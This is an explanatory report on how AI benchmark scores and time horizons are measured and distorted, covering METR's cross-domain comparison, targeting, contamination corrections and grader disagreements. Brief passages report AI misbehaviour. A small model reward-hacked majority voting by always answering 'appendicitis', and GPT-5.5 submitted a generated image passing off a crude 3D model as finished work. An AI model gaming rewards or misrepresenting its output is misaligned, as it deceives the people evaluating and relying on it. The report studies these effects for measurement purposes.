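In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* compared rates of progress in several fields. It is the finished version of Thomas Kwa's preliminary comparison, which prompted the comment about contest maths. METR chose nine benchmarks that had public scores for many leading models and some basis for estimating how long the tasks take people. It then converted the scores into 50% time horizons, which put maths problems, software, computer use and driving in the same units.

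| Field | Time horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Contest maths (Mock AIME, a practice version of the AIME) | Between 50 and 200 minutes or more | About 3 months |
| Software and research (METR's own tasks) | About 100 minutes | About 4 months |
| Other software and reasoning benchmarks | Between 50 and 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer (OSWorld, WebArena) | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar to software and reasoning |
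| Driving (Tesla) | Calculated by a different method | About 20 months |

A horizon that doubles every 3 months grows 16-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 20 months grows about 1.5-fold. After two years the factors are 256 and about 2.3, so a modest error in a doubling time becomes a very large error in a forecast.

Models were far worse at operating a computer than at software or reasoning, but they were improving at about the same rate. METR estimated that computer use lagged by roughly two years. At one doubling every four months, that is six doublings, or a factor of 64, which fits the measured gap. METR found no field in which progress was clearly slower than exponential.

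### From a score to a time horizon

METR assumes that a model's chance of success falls smoothly as tasks get longer:

chance of success = σ(β × log₂(horizon / task length))

The slope β is how much the log-odds of success fall each time the task length doubles. When a task is as long as the model's horizon, the log term is log₂(1) = 0, so the chance of success is 50%. For multiple-choice tests, METR adds a term for lucky guesses.

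If a benchmark reports results for individual tasks or levels of difficulty, METR can estimate both the horizon and the slope. If the benchmark reports only an overall score, METR assumes a slope of 0.6, the average on its own tasks, and looks for the horizon that would produce that score.

Suppose a benchmark has three tasks, which take people 15 minutes, one hour and four hours. A model with a horizon of one hour should pass them 77%, 50% and 23% of the time, for an average of 50%. Other scores convert as follows:

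| Score | Estimated horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 hour |
| 62% | 2 hours |
| 73% | 4 hours |
| 82% | 8 hours |
| 89% | 16 hours |

The last two horizons are longer than any task on the benchmark. A rise from 82% to 89% doubles the estimate from eight hours to 16, even though nobody has tested the model on a task of either length. METR warns that many of its horizons are extrapolations of this kind.

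The method also depends on longer tasks being harder for models. METR left video questions out of its main results because video length had little effect on accuracy. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, mostly because accuracy falls so slowly as videos get longer.

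### How targeting enters a horizon

Targeting, the extra log-odds a model gains on one benchmark by training on similar tasks, has a simple effect on METR's formula:

β × log₂(horizon / length) + targeting = β × log₂(horizon × 2^(targeting/β) / length)

Targeting multiplies the estimated horizon by 2^(targeting/β). If the slope β is 0.6, a targeted gain of 1 log-odds multiplies the horizon by 2^(1/0.6), or about 3.2. At the doubling time for contest maths, that increase equals about five months of progress.

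A flatter slope makes the horizon more sensitive to changes in log-odds. A gain of 1 log-odds doubles the horizon at a slope of 1 but multiplies it by 16 at a slope of 0.25. METR treats a slope below 0.25 as too weak for a horizon to mean much.

If developers target a field once and then stop, its horizon jumps and then grows at the old rate. Its growth rate looks faster only if developers keep increasing the targeting. For example, if general ability adds 1 log-odds a year in every field and targeting adds another 1 a year in one field, that field gains 2 log-odds a year.

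| | Log-odds gained in a year | Doublings in a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability only | 1 | 1.7 | 7.2 months |
| General ability and rising targeting | 2 | 3.3 | 3.6 months |

The second field seems to advance twice as fast, but half of its progress would not carry over to tasks that nobody trained for.

The actual difference between contest maths and METR's software tasks was about one doubling a year. At a slope of 0.6 log-odds per doubling, extra targeting worth 0.6 log-odds a year would produce that difference. An increase of that size would raise a score from 50% to 65%. That much targeting is plausible, but the calculation doesn't show that it happened.

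METR warns that running and grading a benchmark task rarely costs much, so developers can easily raise scores through reinforcement learning. It expects real work in the same field to be harder for models. All its data except the driving figures came from benchmarks, so METR couldn't tell how much harder real work was, or whether models were improving at it more slowly or at the same rate from a lower level.

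### Did maths advance fastest because it is easiest to train on?

The 2025 comment suggests that it did. Written out in full, the argument has five steps, and they are not equally well supported.

| Step | Support | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Contest maths is among the easiest tasks to train on | It has answer keys and needs no images or tools | Little |
| Developers trained on it more than on most other tasks | DeepSeek did for R1, and the commenter had noticed a similar effort at OpenAI | Most developers don't disclose their training mix |
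| This raised maths scores more than other scores | R1 gained 41 points on the AIME and 7 on SWE-bench Verified | Long written reasoning may suit contests better than repairs |
| Contest maths advanced fastest | A doubling time of about 3 months | METR's range for software and reasoning starts at 2 months |
| Ease of training explains this better than other causes do | The order of the fields fits | Several other causes fit too |

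Even the claim that maths was fastest depends on how METR estimated the human times. METR had no timings for Mock AIME, so it assumed that the longest of the 15 questions takes five times as long as the shortest, which gives about 5 to 24 minutes a question in a three-hour exam. It then adjusted the times for difficulty, using estimated success rates for a strong contestant that ran from 98% on the first question to 10% on the last. If METR divided the times by those rates, as it did for OSWorld, and the last question is also the longest, the adjusted times run from about 5 minutes to 4 hours.

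With task times adjusted for contestants' success rates, a model that progresses from the easiest question to the hardest doubles its time horizon 5.6 times instead of 2.3. Without the adjustment, a doubling time of three months would become about seven months. The adjustment is reasonable, because a question that nine in ten strong contestants miss is harder than its time alone suggests. But METR didn't use success rates for its own software tasks, and on OSWorld it applied the same correction to every task, which changes the horizon but not how fast it grows. Some of the apparent speed of progress in maths may therefore come from the adjustment.

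Another possible cause is the large amount of maths in pretraining data. This would explain why performance on maths started ahead. It less convincingly explains why performance grew faster, unless reinforcement learning made better use of what models had already learned from that data.

Poor tools might explain the low scores on screen tasks. METR cites OSWorld's finding that inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures examined. But models did about as badly on the text version of WebArena, so clicking can't be the whole problem. WebArena is still expensive to train on, so its low scores fit the commenter's explanation, but a general weakness at carrying out long sequences of actions could also explain them.

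Commercial demand does not explain well which fields advanced fastest. AI has improved faster at contest problems than at driving, even though few customers pay for answers to contest problems and Tesla has had a strong incentive to improve its driving software. Demand probably helps to explain the rapid progress in programming, but code is also easy to check, so the two causes are hard to separate.

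Some fields may simply be more difficult, and that is much harder to rule out. A self-driving car has to act in real time, and one serious mistake can undo thousands of good decisions, whereas a model working on a maths problem can abandon a bad idea and start again. Driving also differs from contest maths in nearly every property that affects training, so the comparison can't show which difference matters.

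Tesla may also be a poor guide to driving in general. In the discussion of Kwa's preliminary figures, one reader objected that Waymo was closer to the state of the art. Kwa replied that he would have liked to use Waymo's data, but the company didn't publish how often a person had to take over. The *AI Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026) said autonomous vehicles had reached mass-scale deployment. A doubling time based on the field's leader might have been considerably shorter than 20 months.

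The commenter also came up with the explanation after seeing the data, and wished they had tried to predict the results first. With so few fields, someone who already knows their order can find several causes that match it. A prediction would be a better test. If ease of training matters as much as the comment suggests, progress should speed up in a slow field when developers build good training environments for it, but not in a field that remains expensive to train on.

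Ease of training probably partly explains why progress has been faster in contest maths than in screen use and software repair, since R1 shows the same pattern within a single developer's models. It is a much weaker explanation for the gap between maths and driving.

### The tasks behind the METR plot

The same problem can arise within a single field. *How to game the METR plot* objects that progress in 2025 took place between horizons of one and four hours, where METR had only 14 tasks. Most of these were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning engineering, and OpenAI had said it was targeting both skills in its Codex models. METR had also published descriptions of the task collection.

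The post suggests that developers probably chose which skills to work on for reasons other than improving results on the plot, but that the plot would then measure exactly those skills.

In a rough calculation, passing 9 of the 14 tasks instead of 7 raises a model's log-odds of success from 0 to ln(9/5), or about 0.59. At a slope of 0.6, that nearly doubles the horizon. The real change would be smaller, because METR also fits its curve to its other tasks.

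The post's author also suspected that METR's choice of a logistic curve made the exponential trend almost inevitable, and reproduced the trend from overall accuracy alone, without knowing which tasks each model had passed. A METR employee, speaking personally, replied that a quite different curve gave the same trend. Another reader estimated the horizons without assuming any particular curve and got a similar trend with wider error ranges.

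The METR employee gave a simpler explanation. Horizons grow exponentially because models' raw scores have risen at a fairly steady rate and the lengths of METR's tasks are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale. Another commenter noted that Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 75% and GPT-5 about 70%, yet Opus had roughly twice the horizon. A five-point gain would have had much the same effect on the horizon whether it came from training aimed at these kinds of task or from better general ability.

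The post's author accepted that the choice of curve probably didn't matter and said the overlap between METR's topics and developers' priorities was the more serious concern. One of the researchers behind METR's original paper agreed that the number and range of tasks were among its main limitations. Other readers defended the long-term trend, which rests on six years of models and on similar results in other datasets. Those are good reasons to trust that horizons have grown exponentially, but weaker evidence about the rate in any one year or about which of two recent models is ahead.

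METR has since enlarged its set of tasks, but *I underestimated AI capabilities again* notes that it still has far fewer very long tasks than short or medium ones, and that the times humans need for long tasks are more often guessed than measured. Errors in those times affect the newest models' results most.

### Which fields get a benchmark

METR also considers it plausible that researchers choose benchmarks for fields likely to see progress in the months after publication. Adding more benchmarks chosen this way wouldn't correct the resulting bias.

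Suppose models' horizons double every 4 months in five fields of work and every 20 months in five others. Researchers build benchmarks for four of the fast fields and one of the slow ones. The median doubling time in their survey is 4 months, although progress is slower than that in half of the ten fields.

Researchers tend to avoid benchmarks on which every model scores zero for two years, because they learn little from them, and benchmarks that people have to grade, because grading takes a lot of money and time. METR points out that management and nursing are the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, yet its nine benchmarks mostly leave out the main skills of both. It had hardly any data on fields where time horizons were still short, so it couldn't say whether such fields usually catch up or stagnate.

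*The “Length” of “Horizons”* makes a broader version of this objection. It argues that people can write an automatic test for a problem only when they already know exactly what a solution looks like, and that such problems tend to be easier than problems where nobody yet knows what would count as success. Developers can also train models on the test. The essay calls the result "benchmark bias" and concludes that benchmark scores may systematically overestimate what AI can do.

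One reply separates how well models perform from how fast they improve. METR's original study found that models did worse on messier tasks, which have less tidy instructions and conditions, but improved at a similar rate on messy and clean tasks. If that held more widely, benchmarks would give the wrong date for when models gain a particular ability, but roughly the right rate of improvement. Another reader considered the finding weak because even METR's messier tasks were not very messy.

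### Research maths and freelance work

More recent results allow a comparison between a maths benchmark with checkable answers and work that people have to judge. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level maths problems from Epoch AI. In September 2026, the Chinese news site QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%, up from a best score of about 5% when the set came out in July 2025. Epoch AI replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43 in June 2026, so part of the rise may come from the removal of faulty problems, but the rise is too large for corrections to explain most of it.

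The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 freelance projects, including architectural drawings, animations, audio editing and data analysis. A professional takes a median of 11.5 hours to complete one, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Human reviewers compare the model's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. When three reviewers vote on each project, their agreement is 94.4%.

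Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, reports that the best result rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that the July figure covered only 218 projects, because the US government restricted access to the model, Claude Fable 5, before the test was complete. The leaderboard now gives 15.8%.

| | FrontierMath Tier 4 | Remote Labor Index |
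|---|---|---|
| First result | About 5%, July 2025 | 2.5%, October 2025 |
| Latest result | 97.6%, September 2026 | 15.8%, July 2026 |
| Points gained per month | 6.6 | 1.5 |
| Log-odds gained per month | 0.47 | 0.22 |

Maths advanced more than four times as fast in percentage points but only about twice as fast in log-odds. Log-odds are the fairer measure here because a score near zero has to gain a lot of log-odds before it rises by many points. The figures are rough, since one problem can change the log-odds considerably when a model gets nearly all the answers right.

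The rise on the freelance projects reflects larger budgets and better harnesses as well as better models. The original tests allowed $30 of computing per project. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the newer ones allowed $50, or $150 for Fable 5, with up to 24 hours per project. They also added a second agent that criticised the work and sent it back for revision.

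The Center for AI Safety also tested whether an AI judge could replace the human reviewers. It adjusted the judge until the judge's overall acceptance rate matched the human rate on four earlier models, then applied it to two newer models.

| Models | Human reviewers | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models, combined | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

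An automatic judge can exaggerate progress even when it compares individual models well. The human reviewers found that the success rate had roughly doubled, while the automatic judge's scores showed about a sixfold rise, although they ranked the models in nearly the correct order. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make the attractive bathroom picture it submitted, but the 3D model that was supposed to produce the picture was crude. To catch this, a judge has to open and inspect the 3D file, which requires computer skills that the models being judged lack.

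Unlike maths problems, many of these projects also involve images, sound or specialised software, so the slower progress can't be put down to human judging alone. The results also can't be converted into time horizons, because models did no worse on projects that took people longer. Models can finish some digital art in minutes, but they still can't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music.

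Results are less clear on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reports that judges in blind comparisons on 220 tasks rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than an expert's 47.6% of the time. Models came close to experts on GDPval in the same autumn that they failed nearly every project on the Remote Labor Index. Human judging therefore doesn't always produce low scores, and scores depend heavily on the choice of tasks.

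GDPval also contains an exception to the rule that text is easiest. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 won only 14% of comparisons when the output was plain text, against 45% for spreadsheets and 48% for presentations. Text-only maths problems are easy to train on largely because they have answer keys, which professional writing usually lacks. Professional writing is therefore harder to train on, even when it involves no images or tools.

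By autumn 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1* ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first with a rating of 1866 and Kimi K3.1 Pro third with 1856. On the usual scale for such ratings, a ten-point lead means winning about 51% of comparisons. These ratings compare models with each other, so comparing them with the 47.6% from 2025 doesn't show how much closer models have come to professionals.

### The same code under two graders

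The clearest way to isolate the effect of checkability is to have different graders judge the same work. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) did this with repairs to three open-source projects in SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 repairs by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each repair.

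Maintainers are also inconsistent, so METR had them review 47 human repairs that the projects had accepted in the past, and they approved 68%. METR divided the models' approval rates by that figure, so a raw rate of 34% became 50%. The models' corrected approval rates were still, on average, 24 percentage points below their pass rates on the automatic tests. Maintainers would not have accepted about half of the models' repairs that passed the tests.

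Some of the rejected repairs failed to fix the reported fault or broke other code. Others worked but had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. METR doesn't regard these problems as a fixed limit on the models, because each model had a single attempt with no feedback, whereas a human programmer can usually revise a repair after review. It also thinks better instructions might solve many of the problems.

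The study provides much weaker evidence about rates of progress. Approval rates grew 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5 and a 95% confidence interval of about −1 to 20 points. When METR used only the models that had set records, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. On one of the three projects, approval grew faster than test scores. It is therefore far from certain that automatic tests overstated the speed of improvement, although they fairly certainly overstated the quality of the code. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models might do better.

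### Tasks a model can check for itself

Checkability can also help after training has finished. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (Redwood Research, 2026), Ryan Greenblatt estimates that models' 50% time horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to verify and need few new ideas than on METR's software tasks. An example is writing a replacement for an existing program, which can be checked by comparing its behaviour with the original's. He had previously expected the time horizon to be about four times longer.

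At METR's typical slope, a factor of 20 corresponds to 2.6 log-odds, the difference between a 50% and a 93% chance of success. Greenblatt attributes the factor of 20 to two advantages. Developers can train on such tasks more easily, and the model can write its own tests and keep correcting its work until they pass. A model that can detect its mistakes can make many of them on a long task and still succeed.

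He distinguishes tasks that a model can check while working from tasks that only the developer can check, using stored answers or hidden tests. Developers can train models on both. He thinks performance differs much more between these two groups than between tasks that only the developer can check and tasks that are hard for anyone to check. If so, much of the advantage of checkable tasks comes from how a model works on them, and would remain even if developers had trained equally for every task.

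A reader of the same Alignment Forum post suggested that the results on the longest tasks reflect how easy those tasks are to divide into parts, so that a large team of people who knew little about the whole project could also do them. The reader thought this mattered more than training, and expected less impressive results on long tasks that are hard to delegate.

Greenblatt's evidence comes mostly from his own trials and a few public demonstrations, such as a compiler that Claude wrote almost unaided. He judged that the models did three to twelve months of useful human work on two very large software projects, though the code was poor. On a hard AI research problem, they made only a few days to a little over a week of progress, because they were bad at choosing which ideas to pursue. He doesn't identify these tasks, so nobody else can repeat the trials, and his factor of 20 is an informed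 guess.

### Is the gap closing?

Whether models are improving faster at one kind of task than another depends partly on the scale used. Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 have almost no room left to rise, so the percentage-point gap between them and scores on the freelance projects will narrow even if progress on the freelance projects slows. This happens whenever one benchmark reaches its ceiling. Researchers would need harder problems to find out whether models are still improving faster at maths than at freelance work.

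METR's 2025 comparison is hard to update because its software tasks are now too easy for the leading models. Estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270. A two-year lag between software and screen use could have grown, shrunk or stayed the same since then, and these estimates would not reliably show which.

The sixfold rise on the freelance projects in nine months shows that AI models are also improving quickly at hard-to-check work, though larger budgets helped. But Greenblatt's account suggests that differences between software tasks have become wider than he expected. He estimates that horizons on ordinary tasks inside AI companies are two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks, and says this gap isn't growing quickly. Combined with his factor of 20, this means horizons on the easiest tasks to verify would be 40 to 60 times longer than on ordinary company work.

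He also thinks models' judgement (their ability to make sensible choices when the right one isn't obvious) is improving substantially more slowly than their general ability to carry out tasks. Judgement is hard to train because a program can rarely check whether a choice is good when the model makes it. If he is right, models could keep getting better at individual projects while remaining unreliable at deciding which projects are worth doing.

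Even the benchmarks that rely on human judges mostly avoid that kind of work. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index to go along with greater practical usefulness. But they point out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so high scores wouldn't mean a model could do a whole job. The Remote Labor Index, for instance, leaves out projects that require talking to the client.

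## Ways to correct the comparison

A benchmark score can overstate a model's ability because its developer trained it on similar tasks, because it memorized test items, or because testers allowed it more attempts than other models. Researchers have proposed remedies for all three problems, but a remedy for one usually doesn't fix the others.

### Giving every model the same practice

The 2024 study of 56 models trained them all on the same material, which closed most of the gap between older and newer models. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) turned that experiment into a general procedure. In a blog post, Zhang (2026) compares ordinary testing to an exam that students take without shared preparation, so some happen to have covered the right material.

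The procedure needs a benchmark with a training portion. The tester trains each model on that portion, keeps the version that does best on separate validation questions, and scores it on the test portion. Zhang and colleagues did this for 61 models on 24 benchmarks, which required 1,464 trained versions.

Train-before-test is meant to bring every model up to the same level of targeting, not to remove it. In the earlier example, model A had an ability of 0.5 and no targeting, while model B had an ability of 0 and a targeting term of 1.0 on maths.

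| Maths score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 62% | 73% |
| After training that brings both models' targeting to 1.5 | 88% | 82% |
| After training that adds 0.5 to each model's targeting | 73% | 82% |

The correction works in the middle row but fails in the last. It therefore assumes that a model with a lot of practice gains little from more.

Zhang and colleagues used Kendall's τ to test whether the procedure made benchmarks rank models more similarly. Kendall's τ is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76, so the share of model pairs ranked in opposite orders fell from about 24% to 12%. τ rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks, including the two maths benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, where it went from 0.55 to 0.84.

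A single component also explained more of the variation between models after the shared training, 86% compared with 70% before. At least for small models, this favours Epoch AI's "deep" world, in which one ability underlies the scores, and suggests that much of the other variation came from uneven preparation.

But agreement between rankings doesn't prove they are right. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and larger models tend to do better at everything. Once the models are equally prepared, the rankings could agree mostly because they reflect size, in which case they would be little help in comparing two leading models of similar size. Zhang and colleagues also left out six benchmarks because of anomalies during training, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve, so the method may work less well on benchmarks nobody has screened.

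One check suggests that the shared training didn't create the new rankings by itself. Before that training, the team ranked the base models by how well they predicted text written in 2025, after the models' release. This ranking correlated with the benchmark rankings after the training, with an average τ of 0.78. For models already trained to follow instructions, the average τ was only 0.51.

### Practice without a training set

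Many reasoning benchmarks, including the AIME, have no official training set. A tester could train every model to imitate worked solutions from elsewhere, but the result depends heavily on which solutions are used. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) trained copies of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, each on 1,000 examples from one of four public collections. The copies' accuracy on MATH-500 differed by more than 16 points. Worked solutions probably teach ways of reasoning as well as the form of the task, so training on them adds a new difference between models instead of removing the existing one.

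In March 2026, Wang and Heckel published an alternative called test-time reinforcement learning alignment. It begins with reinforcement learning on a single question with a known answer, which teaches the model what an acceptable response looks like. The model then practises on the benchmark's own questions without their answers. It attempts each question 32 times, and the software rewards the attempts that give the most common answer, whether or not that answer is right.

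The choice of starting question changed the MATH-500 result by less than one point. The procedure also used much less computing than supervised training. On GSM8K, it took 6.6 times as long as ordinary testing, compared with 32 times for supervised training.

Majority voting works only if the most common answer tends to be right. When Wang and Heckel left out the starting question on a medical diagnosis benchmark, one small model learned to answer "appendicitis" in 99.93% of its responses. This hacked the reward, because unanimous answers always earn it, but the model scored 25% on the benchmark.

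With both stages in place, large gaps between base models and their fine-tuned versions nearly disappeared. Reported scores put the fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B an average of 27 points ahead of the base model. After alignment they were roughly level. Qwen2.5 had memorised parts of MATH-500, but recall can't be the whole explanation, because the gaps were also small on a set that included the 2025 AIME, which it had not memorised. A version of Llama-3.2-3B showed the same pattern:

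| Benchmark and test | Base model | Fine-tuned version | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, as reported | 0.6% | 50.0% | 49.4 points |
| MATH-500, after alignment | 40.5% | 46.3% | 5.8 points |
| OlympiadBench, as reported | 0.1% | 14.7% | 14.6 points |
| OlympiadBench, after alignment | 9.6% | 12.5% | 2.9 points |

The DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which were trained to imitate a much stronger model, kept their advantage. They had apparently gained something that brief training couldn't provide.

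Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning are really gains in familiarity with the task. But the alignment is reinforcement learning on maths problems, so it could have taught the base models the same reasoning habits that the fine-tuned versions had learned earlier. The experiment shows that the base models needed very little supervision to catch up, but not whether they acquired familiarity or skill. Some of the shrinkage in the gains may also come from differences in testing, since the reported scores came from different papers and the later ones from a single set-up.

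The method doesn't suit programming, because two correct programs can look so different that a majority vote means little. Wang and Heckel have not tried it on tasks that need tools.

### The model as released

Most people use a model as its developer released it, so they may not care how well it would do after more training. For someone who can't train either model, Model B is still the better choice for contest maths, even though A would overtake it after equal training.

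The released maths score is less useful to a customer who wants help with office work, where A is better. A ranks first after equal practice, so the scores after practice are the better guide for this customer, even though neither model will get any practice. They also suit a company that plans to train a model on its own data. Zhang and colleagues recommend ordinary testing to measure a model's readiness and train-before-test to measure what it could achieve after adaptation.

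So far, giving every model the same practice before testing is rarely an option for the leading models, because some commercial developers don't easily allow outsiders to train their models and many newer benchmarks come without training data. Zhang and colleagues tested no model larger than 14 billion parameters, so their results can't show how equal practice would change the ranking of the leading models.

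### Fresh and private questions

Outsiders can test any model they have access to on new questions, even if they can't train it. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents ArxivRollBench, which generates a new test every six months from recent research papers. A program turns passages from the papers into questions in which the model must put shuffled sentences in order, fill gaps with the right sentences, or choose the passage that comes next. The team keeps the questions secret until the test is over, then publishes them so that others can check the results, and doesn't reuse them.

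This approach assumes that a model can't have seen the papers before the test. To estimate how far public scores mislead, Liang and colleagues compare them with the private ones. For one public and one private test in the same field, their "rugged score" is:

2 × (public score − private score) / (public score + private score)

A model with 80% on the public test and 40% on the private one gets 0.67. But putting sentences in order is a different task from answering exam questions, so the gap could reflect difficulty or an unfamiliar format as well as leakage. The format clearly lowered some scores. The published example of a sentence-ordering question has four options, so guessing should score about 25%, but Qwen3-14B scored 4.7% on the computer science questions. The smaller Qwen3-8B scored 31.0%. The tests cut responses off at 50 tokens and required an exact match, so some models probably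 never gave an answer the software could read.

Liang and colleagues also try to measure "biased overtraining", in which a developer improves a model in the fields that benchmarks cover and neglects others. They use the spread of a model's private scores across eight fields, including maths, biology and economics. For the 14 models they list, the spread ranged from 0.22 to 1.30 percentage points, or 2% to 6% of the model's average score.

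These small values don't show that developers trained their models evenly. Every field uses the same three kinds of text question, so the measure can't detect extra training on tasks with answer keys or neglect of tasks with images or tools. For example, a model trained on many contest problems might be no better at ordering sentences from a maths paper. Chance may also account for much of the spread, because many individual scores had standard errors of around one point.

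Fresh questions stop a model from reciting answers, but a developer can still train it in advance on questions of the same kind. This preparation can begin in pretraining. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a way to choose documents by their similarity to benchmark examples. A small classifier learns to recognise the 10% that match best, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring tenth of the text. The selected documents need not contain any test items, so new items wouldn't remove the advantage. Altering the tasks themselves, as MaxxBench does, comes closer to exposing it.

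Public institutes have begun to compare developers' claims with their own test results. In May 2026 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4. According to DeepSeek's own figures, the model was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were roughly two months old. CAISI's tests, some of which were not public, put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

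Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026) reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% on PortBench, a private software benchmark, and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On CAISI's overall scale, DeepSeek had 800 points and Opus 4.6 had 999. In its assessment of another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, CAISI explains that a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If both assessments use the same scale, Opus's 199-point lead multiplies the odds by about three. On a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, Opus would succeed about 76% of the time.

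It isn't clear how much of the six-month difference came from keeping questions private. CAISI also chose different benchmarks, including tests of cybersecurity, and DeepSeek may have reported the benchmarks on which its model did best. A cleaner experiment would split one benchmark at random, publish half, and compare later models on the two halves. A model that did better on the public half would probably have memorised some of it. But the experiment wouldn't detect targeting, because a model trained on similar tasks would do equally well on both halves.

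Liang and colleagues object to permanently private tests because outsiders can't inspect or reproduce them. A faulty question could stay in such a test for years, whereas OpenAI could audit SWE-bench Verified because its tasks were public. CAISI is also a government body judging its country's competitors, which makes independent checks more valuable.

### Planting known test items

*Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (Wei, Li and colleagues, May 2026) proposes that developers put some test items in the training data on purpose, instead of trying to keep them all out. The developer inserts chosen items a known number of times, leaves others out, and measures how confidently the trained model predicts the text of each. Memorised text is usually easier for a model to predict. Comparing the inserted items with those left out shows how much easier, so the developer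 can estimate the probability that the model has memorised any other test item.

The correction then combines two estimates for each item:

credit = P(memorised) × P(correct without memorising) + P(not memorised) × actual result

Suppose a model answers a question correctly, but there is a 90% chance that it memorised the question. If it would otherwise have had a 40% chance of answering correctly, its credit is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 1, or 0.46. An ordinary score would give 1, and the Anti-Hack score would give 0 if it counted the question as leaked.

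Wei and colleagues tested the method on pairs of models with 8 billion parameters. The two models in a pair had the same training, except that one had also seen test items from five benchmarks. The clean model's score therefore showed what the correction ought to produce. In simulated tests of 500 MMLU questions, 30% of them contaminated, the typical errors were as follows:

| Contaminated questions | Times each appeared in training | Error without correction | Error with correction |
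|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1 | 1.8 points | 2.3 points |
| Random | 16 | 6.4 points | 1.4 points |
| Random | 64 or 256 | 13.1 points | 1.8 points |
| Easy ones | 64 or 256 | 0.5 points | 11.2 points |
| Hard ones | 64 or 256 | 29.2 points | 15.4 points |

The method works very well when contamination is heavy and random. It does slight harm when contamination is light, because the detector can barely distinguish items the model has seen once from items it has never seen. When only easy questions have leaked, the correction removes credit for answers the model would have got right anyway. A developer may not know which of these situations applies to a real model.

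A simpler correction, which just gives less weight to items the model has probably memorised, needs only about ten planted examples. Under heavy random contamination, it cut the error from 13.1 points to 6.4. Estimating whether the model would have answered correctly without having memorised the item took several hundred examples. A detector calibrated on planted Wikipedia passages often worked for other benchmarks too, so a developer wouldn't have to plant items from every test.

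The experiment used only exact copies as contamination, so the results may not hold for paraphrases. The method also requires developers to plant the items during training and let others use the results. It corrects only for memorised items, so a model trained on 100,000 new olympiad problems would keep its whole advantage.

### Matching the number of attempts

Testing conditions can create a gap between two models even when their training is comparable. Suppose a model solves a problem in 20% of its attempts. If it gets eight attempts and needs only one success, it passes 83% of the time. A researcher who gave a newly trained model eight attempts and the original model one would report a gain of 63 percentage points, even if the training had no effect.

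Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, argue that many reported gains reflect both better models and more generous testing. They retested published models with the same verifier, similar prompts and matched limits, and averaged the results of 32 attempts at each question.

| Model | Benchmark | Reported | Retested |
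|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 46.7% | 30.9% |
| STILL-3-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 39.3% | 31.5% |
| Polaris-7B-Preview | AIME 2024 | 72.6% | 66.5% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 43.1% | 38.5% |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | AIME 2024 | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| Polaris-7B-Preview | AMC 2023 | 89.0% | 93.6% |

Some of the drops are large enough to erase a headline result, but not all scores fell on retesting. Of the 14 results in the full comparison, eight fell and six rose, with an average drop of about two points. Tu and colleagues treat the differences as evidence that scores are sensitive to testing conditions, since some of the original figures were averaged differently. The AIME is also so short that random variation and settings alone can move a score by three to five points.

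One way to correct the comparison is to plot accuracy against the number of attempts for both the original model and the trained one. If the original model catches up with more attempts, training mainly made solutions it could already produce more likely. If a gap remains at any number of attempts, training may have added new abilities. Researchers have reported both patterns. Even when the original model catches up, the training may still be valuable, because a customer without a verifier can't pick out the one correct answer from 64 attempts.

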